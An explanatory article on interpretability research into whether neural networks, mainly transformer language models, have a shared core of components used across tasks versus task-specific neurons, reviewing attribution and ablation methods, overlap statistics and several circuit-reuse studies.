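# Shared and task-specific components in neural networks: the evidence across tasks, model families and scales

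## What a shared core is and how it is measured

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program does its job well. Nobody decides which part of the network will do what, so researchers have to find out afterwards how a trained network divides its work. Several groups have reported the same broad pattern, in which a small set of parts serve almost every task and a larger set each serve only one task or domain.

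A shared core is the set of units that a given measurement selects for all, or nearly all, of the tasks tested. A unit is any part of the network that a study counts or removes. A task-specific unit is one that the measurement selects for a single task, and whose removal harms that task much more than others. Both definitions depend on the measurement, so two studies of the same network can reach different results without either being wrong.

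### The parts of a transformer

Most of the evidence comes from language models, and nearly all of these are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For every token it keeps a long list of numbers, 3,072 of them in Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta with about three billion weights. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this list, the residual stream, as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. Each layer of the model takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the result as a plain sum:

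stream after layer ℓ = starting list + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + … + (attentionℓ + MLPℓ)

The formula leaves out a rescaling step, but the contributions still add up, so a researcher can remove one from the sum and see how the answer changes.

The two terms for each layer represent two kinds of component. One kind, the attention head, moves information between tokens. For each token, a head computes how relevant each earlier token is, combines information from those tokens in proportion to their relevance, and adds the result to the stream. A layer has many heads working in parallel, and their outputs add together, so each head can be treated as a separate unit.

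An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block consists of neurons and works on one token at a time. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a simple function to get its activation. In the original transformer, this function turns negative results into zero. The neuron then multiplies its output vector, a fixed list of numbers, by the activation and adds the result to the stream. Newer models compute the activation in a slightly more complicated way, but each neuron still detects a pattern in the stream and adds its output vector in response. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 MLP blocks of 8,192 neurons each, or 229,376 neurons in all.

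The grain of a study is the size of the units it works with, which can be single neurons or something coarser. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses both neurons and components, where a component is one attention head or one whole MLP block. The models it studies have between 234 and 1,188 components, and several hundred times as many neurons.

Neurons are awkward units to study because many respond strongly to several concepts with no obvious connection, a property called polysemanticity. Some researchers therefore look for directions instead. A direction is a particular combination of the numbers in the stream. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse a request, depending on whether one adds or subtracts it. They also warn that finding one such direction does not rule out others that have the same effect.

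A circuit is a small set of units, and the connections between them, that causes a behaviour. The best-known one involves induction heads. For each token, a head in an early layer records which token came before it. A head in a later layer uses these records to find where the current token last appeared, and raises the probability of the token that followed it there. These two heads let a model continue a pattern it has seen only once.

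### Attribution and ablation

The direct way to learn what a unit does is to ablate it, which means removing its contribution and measuring how much worse the model performs. One can set the contribution to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input. Ablating neurons one by one takes a lot of compute because it requires a separate run of the model for each neuron on every example.

So most studies start from an attribution score, an estimate of how much a unit contributes to the right answer. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a common form:

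score = a × ∂P/∂a

Here a is the neuron's activation, P is the probability the model gives to the right answer, and ∂P/∂a is the gradient, the rate at which P changes when a changes slightly. One backward pass through the model computes the gradients for all neurons. If a neuron's activation is 2 and its gradient is 0.05, the score is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, an estimate that zeroing the neuron would lower P by ten percentage points. The estimate assumes that P changes linearly with a, so it can be far off when the true relation is curved.

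Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, use a variant that compares two prompts, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and multiplies the gradient by the difference in activation between them. A neuron with the same activation on both prompts scores zero, even if the model would do badly without it. The method therefore finds only neurons that distinguish one sum from another. A study that zeroes units will also pick up neurons that keep the model working in general, so it may find a larger shared core in the same model.

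Scores for single neurons can also be mostly noise. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) compares neuron scores computed on two separate halves of the data. Their rank correlation was 0.059, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Scoring neurons in groups of 100 raised the correlation to 0.78. The effects of removing neurons individually also did not add up to the effect of removing them together. Across 50 groups, removing the whole group had a positive effect in 90% of cases, while the sum of its members' separate effects was negative every time. A list of "important neurons" therefore needs evidence that a second sample of data would produce roughly the same list.

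### Shared across tasks, or across models

"Shared" can mean that several tasks use a unit within one model, or that a matching unit appears in another model. These properties are independent, so a unit can have both, either one alone, or neither. Sharing across models is harder to define because neurons are numbered arbitrarily. Reordering the neurons in a block along with their weights leaves the model's computation unchanged. Neuron 500 in one model therefore has no natural counterpart in another, and researchers have to match units by what they do.

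- **Shared across tasks and recurring across models.** Induction heads are a good candidate. They continue patterns whatever the text is about, and Elhage and colleagues found them in small models and expected the idea to hold, at least in part, for much larger ones. Neurons that recur in independently trained models belong here only if they also serve many tasks.
- **Shared across tasks, but known from one model.** Li and Subramani list 17 components of Llama-3.2-3B that the circuits of all six of their tasks have in common. They leave the same exercise in other models to future work.
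- **Specific to a domain, with a pattern that recurs.** Han and colleagues find sets of neurons that serve one domain, such as language or social reasoning, and in six models much the same tasks share neurons. What recurs is the pattern of sharing. The study does not match individual neurons between models.
- **Specific to a task and known from one model.** The individual neurons that Li and Subramani select for addition in, say, Gemma 2 count as this kind until someone matches them to neurons elsewhere.

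### Three meanings of "Pareto", and how much inequality is normal

The claim that a few units have most of the effect might be described as "Pareto", a word with more than one meaning. In everyday use it refers to the 80/20 rule of thumb, that a fifth of the causes produce four fifths of the effects. In statistics, a Pareto distribution is a power law, in which the frequency of a value x falls in proportion to x^(−α) for some constant α, so values hundreds of times larger than the smallest still occur occasionally.

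The remaining meaning, Pareto optimality, is unrelated to inequality. An option is Pareto-optimal if no other option beats it on one criterion without losing on another, and the Pareto-optimal set contains all such options. *SelectInfer* (Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues, 2026) tests two slimmed-down versions of Llama-3.2-3B on a small circuit board. The first stores the weights at low precision and scored 37.64 on German-to-English translation at 6.41 tokens per second. The second uses the paper's own method, which computes only some of the neurons, and scored 25.68 at 9.85 tokens per second. The first translates better and the second runs faster, so both are Pareto-optimal within this pair.

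To measure inequality itself, line up all units from the smallest contribution to the largest. The Lorenz curve L(x) is the share of the total that comes from the first fraction x of the line. If all units contribute equally, L(x) = x, a straight diagonal. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve:

G = 1 − 2 ∫₀¹ L(x) dx

It runs from 0, where all contribute equally, to nearly 1, where one unit contributes everything.

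An 80/20 split is not very impressive, according to *Formalization of the generalized Pareto principle and structural typicality of the 20/80-rule* (Hippeläinen, 2026). The paper looks for the fraction p of inputs that yields a fraction 1 − p of outputs. Some such p always exists, because as p grows from 0 to 1, the share of output rises from 0 to 1 while 1 − p falls from 1 to 0, and the two must cross. Only the value of p is therefore informative. For datasets of 100 to 100,000 values, Hippeläinen calculates a p between 0.15 and 0.26 if the values follow an exponential distribution, and between 0.20 and 0.29 if they follow a normal distribution. Six real datasets that fit a power law, including book sales and the severity of terrorist attacks, gave 0.024 to 0.15, more lopsided than 20/80, so a split near 20/80 is poor evidence even for a power law.

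Hippeläinen's "inputs" are slices of the range of values, so the result concerns how many data points fall into a fifth of that range. For a network, the question is what share of the total the top fifth of units hold. The numbers change, but the conclusion mostly holds, because the top fifth can hold more than half of the total without any special organisation. If contributions follow an exponential distribution, the top fifth hold 0.2 × (1 + ln 5), or about 52%, with a Gini coefficient of 0.5. Attribution scores are more unequal because each is a product of two numbers. If both factors vary independently along a bell curve centred on zero, the top fifth hold about 59% of the total size of the scores. If each score is a product of many random factors, the share can reach 80%, which takes a standard deviation of about 1.7 in the logarithm.

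So a report that 20% of neurons account for 60% or even 80% of the attribution is weak evidence of a core. Unequal attribution within one task also does not show whether the same neurons rank highest in another.

### A toy network with five tasks and twenty units

For example, a network might have units numbered 1 to 20 and perform tasks A to E. A measurement selects units 1–4 for every task and three more units for each task alone: 5–7 for A, 8–10 for B, and so on up to 17–19 for E. It never selects unit 20. Each task has a set of seven units, and the shared core is units 1–4, a fifth of the network.

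The standard measure of overlap between two sets is the Jaccard index, the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Tasks A and B have four units in common and ten between them, so J = 0.4. The same holds for every other pair.

Suppose that each core unit does 16% of the work on every task, and each task-specific unit does 12% of the work on its own task. Averaged over the five tasks, the top fifth of units do 64% of the work and the Gini coefficient is 0.46. For task A alone, the coefficient is 0.67, because thirteen of the twenty units do nothing for A. The same network gives both values, so a Gini coefficient means little unless it is clear whether it describes a single task or an average.

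Now remove units. The intact network scores 90% on each task. Removing the core costs every task 50 percentage points, while removing one task's own three units costs that task 20 points and each other task 2. (Let the losses add up, which real networks do not guarantee.) Li and Subramani measure specificity with a gap:

specificity gap of A = D(A, A) − average of D(A, B) over all other tasks B

D(A, B) is the number of points that task A loses when the researcher removes the units selected for task B. Removing A's own seven units lowers A's score by 70 points. Removing B's seven lowers it by 52, because B's set contains the core, so the gap is 18 points. If the researcher keeps the core, removing only the units unique to A lowers A's score by 20 points, and removing only those unique to B lowers it by 2. The gap is still 18 points, but the ratio of the two losses has risen from 1.3 to 10.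 The same network can therefore look quite different depending on whether a study reports ratios or gaps.

There is one more check. Taking any seven units out of twenty will do some damage, whatever they are for. Li and Subramani therefore remove an equal number of random units from outside the circuit, with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks, and compute

necessity = (accuracy after the random removal − accuracy after removing the circuit) / intact accuracy

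If ablating seven random units lowers task A's score by 5 points, the value is (85 − 20) / 90, or 0.72. A value near zero would mean that the selected units matter no more than any others.

### How much overlap to expect from chance

Two sets can overlap without any reason at all. Suppose that each of two sets takes in every unit independently with probability p. A given unit lands in both sets with probability p², and in at least one of them with probability 2p − p². The expected Jaccard index is the ratio of the two:

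p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

Feng, Guo and Hu (2023) prove this in *Average Jaccard Index of Random Graphs* for the sets of neighbours in a random network of points, where the mathematics is the same. The baseline depends heavily on how many units a study selects. If a study keeps the top 0.1%, the index expected by chance is 0.0005, so an index of 0.01 is twenty times the baseline. The baseline rises to 0.05 if the study keeps 10% of units and to 0.25 if it keeps 40%.

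In the toy network p is 0.35, so the baseline is 0.21, and the observed overlap is 0.4. This excess is weak evidence for a core, because two random sets of seven units share four or more about 15% of the time. The probability that five random sets all share the same four units is below one in ten million. The evidence for a core in this network therefore comes almost entirely from the number of tasks that share the same units.

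For small sets, an exact test is better than the average. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) gives one for two sets of ten attention heads, based on the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement. With 500 heads to choose from, two random sets share two or more heads only about 1.5% of the time, even though an overlap of two gives a Jaccard index of just 0.11.

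The formula assumes sets of equal size. When the sizes differ, the index cannot exceed the size of the smaller set divided by that of the larger. Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, where they compared the weights that models use for mathematics in four languages. English had the largest set, which enlarges its union with any other language's set, and they give this as one possible reason why English and Hindi overlap less than German and Hindi.

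It also assumes that every unit has the same chance of selection, which is rarely true. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) raises the objection that frequently selected neurons will often appear together even without any specific relationship. For example, if half the neurons are selected with probability 0.7 and the other half with probability 0.1, the average is 0.4, but two lists drawn this way share about 62% of their members rather than 40%. These frequently selected neurons get in the way when the aim is to find out whether translation and summarisation have something special in common, but they are exactly what a search for a shared core is looking for. The remaining question for that search is why they are selected so often.

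### SelectInfer: a core of active neurons

The baseline is easy to work out in an experiment by Kabakibo and colleagues, who ran Llama-3.2-3B on 100 prompts from each of three tasks: questions about everyday physical situations, summaries of news articles, and translation from German. In every layer, they ranked the neurons by the absolute size of their activation and kept the top 40% for each task. Averaged over layers, the lists for any two tasks overlapped by 68 to 72%, and the lists for all three by about 60%.

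If these figures give the share of one list that also appears on the others, chance predicts 40% for a pair and 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% for all three. The observed overlap is too far above this to be luck in layers with thousands of neurons. A crude model in which a quarter of all neurons are on every list and the remaining places are filled at random fits quite well, giving 70% for pairs and 64% for all three. So roughly a quarter of the neurons in this network are highly active on all three tasks.

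The same paper's evidence for task-specific neurons is much weaker. Kabakibo and colleagues split each task's prompts into ten chunks and found that the chunks' lists overlapped by 58.6 to 69.5%, which they interpret as evidence that each task has its own consistent set. But lists from different tasks overlapped by 68 to 72%. The comparison is not quite fair because small chunks are noisier, though it hardly suggests that each task has its own active set. The paper also reports that "task-specific" neurons overlap by only 24 to 26% between tasks, but it doesn't define the measure, and it describes the procedure in almost the same words as the one that gave 68 to 72%. If the measure is a Jaccard index, 25% is exactly what chance predicts for lists of this length.

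The bigger difficulty is that these measures are all based on activity. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) points out that activation shows how strongly a neuron responds to an input, but not how much it influences later computation. A very active neuron may have a tiny output vector. Later layers may not use its output, or another neuron may cancel it. A polysemantic neuron may also count as "shared" even if it serves two tasks in entirely different ways.

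Kabakibo and colleagues ran a partial control. They loaded only 70% of the neurons into memory, chosen either by their activity rankings or at random, and ran an existing speed-up method on those neurons. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, Llama-3.2-3B scored 11.60 with neurons chosen by ranking and 0.26 with random ones. The difference was much smaller for Qwen2.5-3B, a model from Alibaba, which scored 35.69 and 29.65. But the 70% chosen by ranking mixes neurons that rank high for the task with neurons that rank high for all tasks, so the test supports the ranking as a whole but does not isolate the shared core.

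In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested rankings by activity more directly. They ranked what they call neuron rows, which are single rows of a weight matrix that each produce one output number. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ranking by average activation was nearly the same whether they computed it from 8 texts or 128 (rank correlation 0.994). But when they zeroed the 30% of rows ranked lowest, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose to about 140,000. It was 66 when they used a combination of two attribution methods to choose the 30%.

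The most active rows do matter, since zeroing the top 30% also wrecked the model. However, the ranking places essential rows among the least active. A core made up of the most active neurons, like the one in SelectInfer, will probably contain important units, but it can miss essential ones that are never very active, and a higher overlap between tasks does not reveal them.

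## Two tasks that use the same attention heads

Circuit studies start from a model's answer and trace back which units produced it, rather than ranking units by activity. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) did this for one small task in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, and found a circuit of 26 attention heads. But if every task had its own circuit, a complete set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) therefore traced the circuit for another task and compared the two. Researchers already knew that many tasks use induction heads, but nobody had shown that tasks share a larger structure.

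### Names and coloured objects

Researchers call the original task indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the model should continue with "Mary". A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

A prompt in the coloured-objects task might describe a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table, and then ask what colour the pencil is. Each prompt begins with a solved example of the same kind, so that the model answers with a colour.

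GPT-2 Small does poorly on the coloured-objects task, so Merullo and colleagues used GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads in 24 layers. On 1,000 prompts per task, the model always ranked the right name above the wrong one, but it gave the right colour only 49.6% of the time. Its answer was always one of the three colours in the prompt, so random guessing among them would be right 33% of the time.

Merullo and colleagues chose the coloured-objects task because its solution looked similar to that of the other task. Both tasks require the model to choose one of a few candidates in the prompt and copy it. Their result therefore concerns two tasks that ought to have something in common, rather than an arbitrary pair.

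### Path patching

Ablating a head shows whether it matters, but not whether it acts on the answer directly or through other heads. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, can tell these apart. It needs two prompts with different answers. Prompt A might be the one above, where John gives the drink and the answer is "Mary". In prompt B, Mary gives the drink and the answer is "John". To test whether an early head affects the answer through a particular later head, the method takes four runs:

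1. Run the model on A and store the output of every component.
2. Do the same for B.
3. Run B again, but give the early head its output from A. Hold all other heads at their stored values from B, and let only the later head respond to the change. Store its new output.
4. Run B once more, replacing only the later head's output with the new one. Measure how far the logits (the scores for each possible next token) move from "John" towards "Mary".

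The third run holds the other heads fixed, so the early head cannot affect the later one through them. It still lets the MLP blocks change, so the method traces paths between heads only.

Merullo and colleagues began with the heads that affect the logits directly, then worked backwards to the heads that affect those, and so on. At each stage they also recorded whether the earlier head changes the later head's query (what the head looks for), its keys (what each earlier token offers as a match) or its values (what the head copies).

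### Which heads the tasks share

In the name task, duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Inhibition heads pass this information to the final token, where they change the mover heads' queries so that the mover heads attend less to "John". The mover heads copy whatever they attend to, which is now mostly "Mary".

In the coloured-objects task, mostly the same heads detect that "pencil" has occurred before. But here content-gatherer heads carry the information to the final token, and they steer the mover heads towards the right colour instead of away from a wrong one.

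| Heads | Name task | Coloured objects |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token and induction heads | Detect the repeated name | Detect the repeated object |
| Inhibition heads | Turn mover heads away from the repeated name | Active, but with no useful effect |
| Content-gatherer heads | Not in the circuit | Turn mover heads towards the object's colour |
| Mover heads | Copy the remaining name | Copy a colour |
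| Negative mover head | Lowers the score of the repeated name | Mostly idle |

Merullo and colleagues tested the content-gatherer heads by blocking their attention to the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, about the level of guessing. Doing the same to random heads in the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

They then took the top 2% of heads at each stage for each task, which gave a circuit of 29 heads for the name task and one of 28 for coloured objects. The circuits share 25 of their 32 distinct heads, a Jaccard index of 78%, compared with about 4% for two random sets of the same sizes. Three inhibition heads and the negative mover head belong only to the name task, and three content-gatherer heads belong only to coloured objects.

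The method does not find this much overlap everywhere. A task that asks for a year later than a given one shares only 4 of its 18 components with coloured objects, and recalling capital cities shares 4 of 16, all of them mover heads. (With another method, Li and Subramani later found that unrelated tasks also share components.)

The overlap also depends on the model. In a preliminary check on larger versions of GPT-2, Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the strongest direct effect on each task's answer. The tasks shared five of the ten in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Even in XL, five of the top ten heads for the name task play the same role in both tasks, four as mover heads and one as a negative mover head. The larger model seems to have more heads that can play each role, and the two tasks rely on different ones.

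### Repairing one circuit with the other

In the coloured-objects task, the inhibition heads attend to right and wrong colours on the table alike, so their signal does not help. To test the effect of giving these heads a useful target, Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours, and changed nothing else.

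Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head raised it to 78.1%.

These figures are weak evidence of the model's ability, because the experimenters had to know the right answer to point the heads at the wrong ones. The negative mover head also lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so its success is unsurprising. The response of the mover heads, which the experimenters had not altered, is more informative. Their attention to wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

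The intervention is stronger evidence than the 78% overlap, because two tasks can share a head but use it for different things, and the overlap score would be the same. In the name task, inhibition heads turn mover heads away from a candidate, so they should also turn them away from a colour when made to attend to it. They did, even though the colour task has different words and grammar. The connection between the two groups of heads therefore works in both tasks, although GPT-2 Medium does not use it well for colours without the intervention.

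*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) later found that, in GPT-2 Small, much of the signal an inhibition head sends through this connection lies along a single direction in the stream. Changing the signal along that direction switches the mover head from avoiding the first name to avoiding the second, whatever the names are, so the signal indicates a position. The same heads are active when a prompt lists several objects and repeats all but one, and the model has to name the missing one. When the experimenters set the signal by hand, accuracy with three objects rose from 64% to 86%, though here too they used the position of the right answer.

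### The same facts with a different instruction

The name and colour prompts differ in text as well as task, so a head that behaves differently may just be reacting to different words. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, kept the facts the same and changed only the question. Each prompt states whether a small graph has an arrow from A to B, from B to C, and from A to C. The question is either whether the path from A through B to C is complete or whether the direct arrow from A to C exists.

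They studied five models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights: Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Falcon-H1. In each, they followed three heads at increasing depth (H1, H2 and H3) and one later point in the stream. They shifted a head's output by a fixed amount in both directions and measured the resulting change later in the model, which they call influence. In the smaller Falcon model, when the question changed from the path to the direct arrow, H1's influence on H3 rose from 0.0107 to 0.0238 and its influence on the later point in the stream fell from 0.0446 to 0.0346.

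Mohapatra and Bassett also report that a change of task alters the pattern of influence more than the pattern of importance, which is how much ablation reduces the model's support for the right answer. This comparison is weak because the later point in the stream dominates the importance figures and hides what happens to the heads. For the heads alone, influence changed more in two of the four models compared and importance changed more in the other two, and none of the differences was statistically clear.

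A further experiment on Gemma and Qwen is more convincing. The instruction now asks for either fact 1 or fact 2. Mohapatra and Bassett computed the average difference this choice makes to the stream, and added it at an early layer while the prompt still asked for fact 1. They also did the reverse. On all 512 prompts where the two facts call for different answers, both models switched to the answer for the other fact. Random changes of the same size altered no answers.

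The heads also switched from responding to one fact to responding to the other. To see which facts a head responds to, the researchers flipped one fact at a time and measured the squared change in the head's output. For H3 in Gemma, the edit changed this score from 16.4 to 0.1 for fact 1 and from 0.2 to 16.7 for fact 2. The swap in Qwen was nearly as complete, and most heads in the later layers of both models switched in the same way.

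To test whether the task also changes how heads affect each other, Mohapatra and Bassett built two linear maps for each prompt, one before the edit and one after. Each map predicts the change in H3 from a change in H2. They then changed H2's representation of a fact and compared the predictions with the actual change in H3. In Gemma, the map for the current condition had 53.6% less squared error than the average of the two maps. In Qwen, the improvement was 5.0%, and even the better map had only about 19% less error than predicting no change. The evidence that the task alters this connection therefore comes mostly from Gemma.

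These heads also have little effect on the answer individually. Restoring H2 or H3 to its output from before the edit reversed at most 1.6% of the edit's effect. The experiment shows how heads change with the task, but H2 and H3 do not determine the answer.

### Sharing a component without sharing a computation

An attention head has the same weights in every task, so in a literal sense it always computes the same function. A more useful question is whether a researcher who knows the head's role in one task can predict its effect in another. If so, the tasks share a computation as well as a component.

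The mover heads pass this test, and so does their connection with the inhibition heads. The duplicate-token heads only partly pass. They detect a repetition in both tasks, but the result marks what the mover heads should avoid in one task and what they should copy in the other.

Gemma's switch from fact 1 to fact 2 is harder to classify. If H3 reports whichever fact the question asks for, it does the same computation on a different input. Some heads seem to work like this. Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, found heads in a 70-billion-weight Llama model that pick out the items in a list that meet a condition, such as being a fruit. Copying the heads' queries from a prompt about fruit into one about vehicles made the model choose the fruit. This worked in 86% of cases for types of object and 84% for people's professions, but only 4% for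 rhymes.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the heads and their contents separately. Finding the first matching item in a list and finding the last use largely the same heads, but a condition copied from one task to another transfers poorly. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example from Llama-3.1-8B. One head's output corresponds to words like "cities" when the task is to name a capital, and to "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker.

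One reason is that a head is a fairly coarse unit. Li and Subramani point out that two tasks will share a head even if they rely on different features inside it. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits a GPT-2 head into separate directions and finds that one attends to the start of the text while another picks out names and objects.

Even when two tasks use all the same heads, researchers may not have understood the computation. The recipe for the name task should fail when both names occur twice, yet GPT-2 Small still prefers the right name about 89% of the time. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) traced the circuit for such prompts and found every head of the original, with some extra connections, although the recipe did not explain the model's success.

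A shared head can help one task and harm another. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, identified six heads in Pythia-410M, a small research model, that work against the right answer when the model has to infer a rule about pairs of numbers. Removing them raised accuracy on this task from 54.6% to 61.4% (guessing gives 50%). When the task was to name the opposite of a word, removing the same heads lowered the right answer's logit by 1.56. Ranking heads by the size of their effect, regardless of direction, would therefore identify these six as important for both tasks.

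## Six tasks in five models: the core depends on the size of the units

The name task and the coloured-objects task have similar solutions, so the 78% overlap between their circuits is not very surprising. Li and Subramani ran a harder test by comparing six tasks, most of which have little in common. They ran each comparison once with whole components as the units and once with single neurons. They found a large shared core of components but almost no shared core of neurons, in the same models and on the same prompts.

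Three of the tasks are adding two-digit numbers, working out whether an expression such as "true and (false or true)" is true, and the name task. The other three are multiple-choice. One asks for the colour of an object in a short text, and the other two use the easy and the hard questions from ARC, a collection of school science exams. The models are Google's Gemma 2 2B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, the instruction-following versions of both, and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. Li and Subramani used 1,000 examples of each task to find the circuits and 200 others to measure the effect of removing them.

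### How 1,000 examples become one circuit

Each example has a corrupted twin that looks similar but has a different answer. The twin of a sum is another sum, and the twin of a multiple-choice question has its options in a different order. The main attribution method, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), multiplies the difference in activation between the two inputs by a gradient. Han and colleagues do the same, but EAP-IG averages the gradient over five points on the straight line between the inputs. A gradient from one point can be close to zero even for a unit that matters a lot, and averaging makes this less likely. The second method, relevance patching (RelP), also multiplies a difference in activation by a gradient, but it treats certain quantities, such as the attention pattern, as constants when computing the gradient.

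The top K% of units by score make up the circuit Cᵢ for example i. A task's consensus circuit S contains every unit c that appears in at least a fraction P of these n = 1,000 circuits:

S = { c : (number of circuits Cᵢ that contain c) / n ≥ P }

Reuse is the share of a single example's circuit that belongs to the consensus circuit, averaged over the examples:

reuse = (1/n) × Σᵢ |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

In Llama-3.2-3B, for instance, the top 10% of components is 70 components. If 62 of them belong to the consensus circuit, reuse for that example is 89%. Necessity is the same measure used for the toy network. It is how much more accuracy the model loses without the circuit than without a random set of the same size and mix, as a share of the intact model's accuracy.

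The main results use K = 10% and P = 50%, so a unit is in the consensus circuit if it ranks in the top tenth for at least half the examples.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

### The same components for every task

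The components that matter for one arithmetic problem are mostly the same ones that matter for other arithmetic problems and for science questions. Under EAP-IG, the consensus circuits of two different tasks have a mean Jaccard index of 0.56, compared with about 0.05 for two random sets of the same size. Removing a task's own circuit by setting its components to zero reduced performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. The gap was also small, at 1.6 points, when components were set to their average values instead.

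In the RelP column, the mean specificity gap of 5.4 points combines about 13 points in each of the two Gemma models with roughly zero in the other three. The necessity of 0.11 is a bigger problem, because it means that ablating random components did nearly as much damage as ablating the ones RelP selected, so the low specificity gap is not very informative.

Necessity also varies by task. It is low for the true-or-false expressions at both unit sizes. This is easy to explain in Gemma 2 2B, because the model gets 51% of the test expressions right, about what guessing would give, and so has hardly any performance to lose.

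Li and Subramani then tested whether the components outside the overlap between circuits are task-specific. For each pair of tasks A and B, they separated the components in both circuits from those only in A's and those only in B's, and removed each group on its own. Here they used P = 100%, so a component had to rank in the top tenth for every example. Removing the shared group did the most damage for every task except addition. Removing the components found only in one task's circuit generally harmed the other tasks at least as much as that task, so these components were not specific to it.

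Addition was the exception. Removing its own group destroyed 95% of the accuracy on sums and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. In both Llama models, the circuit for addition contains all 28 MLP blocks, while the other tasks' circuits leave some out, so this group probably includes several whole blocks. General damage from removing so much can't fully explain the loss on sums, because the other tasks kept three quarters of their accuracy.

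### Neurons and features

At the level of neurons, reuse drops to 3.9% and the specificity gap rises to 29.4 points. The neuron circuits for different tasks barely overlap, except those for the two sets of science questions, which have a Jaccard index between 0.35 and 0.56 depending on the model.

A reuse of 3.9% is more than chance would produce. In Llama-3.2-3B, each example's circuit contains about 23,000 neurons, and the consensus circuits contain from about 200 (the hard science questions) to about 6,800 (object colours). If each example's circuit were a random tenth of the neurons, practically no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 circuits. So each task has a stable set of neurons, though that set is only a small part of what the model uses on any one example.

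The overlap between tasks is also higher than chance, though tiny. The addition circuit has about 900 neurons and shares about 51 of them with the average circuit for another task in the same model, while random sets of these sizes would share about nine. Llama-3.2-3B may therefore have a shared core of neurons, but it would be a few dozen out of 229,376.

The neuron circuits are task-specific only to a degree. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a task's own circuit eliminated all of the model's accuracy on addition and between 55% and 72% of its accuracy on the three multiple-choice tasks. Removing another task's neurons still eliminated 26% to 31% of its accuracy on these tasks. The gap between the effects of removing a task's own circuit and another task's also shrinks as the circuits grow, from 29.4 points at K = 10% to 18.1 at K = 30%.

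Neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so a better choice of unit might give circuits that are both consistent and specific. Li and Subramani tried this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network trained to rewrite the model's stream as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a long list. Keeping the number of active features low is meant to make each one stand for a single concept. Li and Subramani used the autoencoders Google published for Gemma 2 2B, one for each of the 26 layers, with about 426,000 features in total.

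The results for features were similar to those for neurons. Mean reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model and at least 91% for components on every task. Most of the difference between features and neurons came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. The specificity gap was 28.3% of a task's intact accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons, though feature circuits had about a tenth as many units. Using autoencoders with four times as many features did not change the result on the three tasks Li and Subramani rechecked.

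The name task may help explain why fine-grained circuits vary so much. The model still answered every prompt correctly without the 256 features in the task's consensus circuit. But removing each example's own top features made the right name far less likely, lowering its log-probability by 12 to 20 (in natural-log units). Li and Subramani conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from one example to the next. A feature that responds to "Mary", for instance, doesn't help when the answer is "Tom". A fine-grained consensus circuit can therefore leave out the features that determine the answer.

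### The 17 components common to all six tasks

In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads appear in the consensus circuits of all six tasks. Some of this overlap is expected by chance, because each circuit contains between about 16 and all 28 of the model's MLP blocks. But if the blocks in each circuit were chosen at random, only about three would appear in all six, rather than 14, so some blocks do rank consistently higher than others.

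The three shared heads are even harder to explain by chance. Each circuit contains roughly 30 to 45 of the model's 672 heads. If these were chosen at random, the odds against even one head appearing in all six circuits would be tens of thousands to one.

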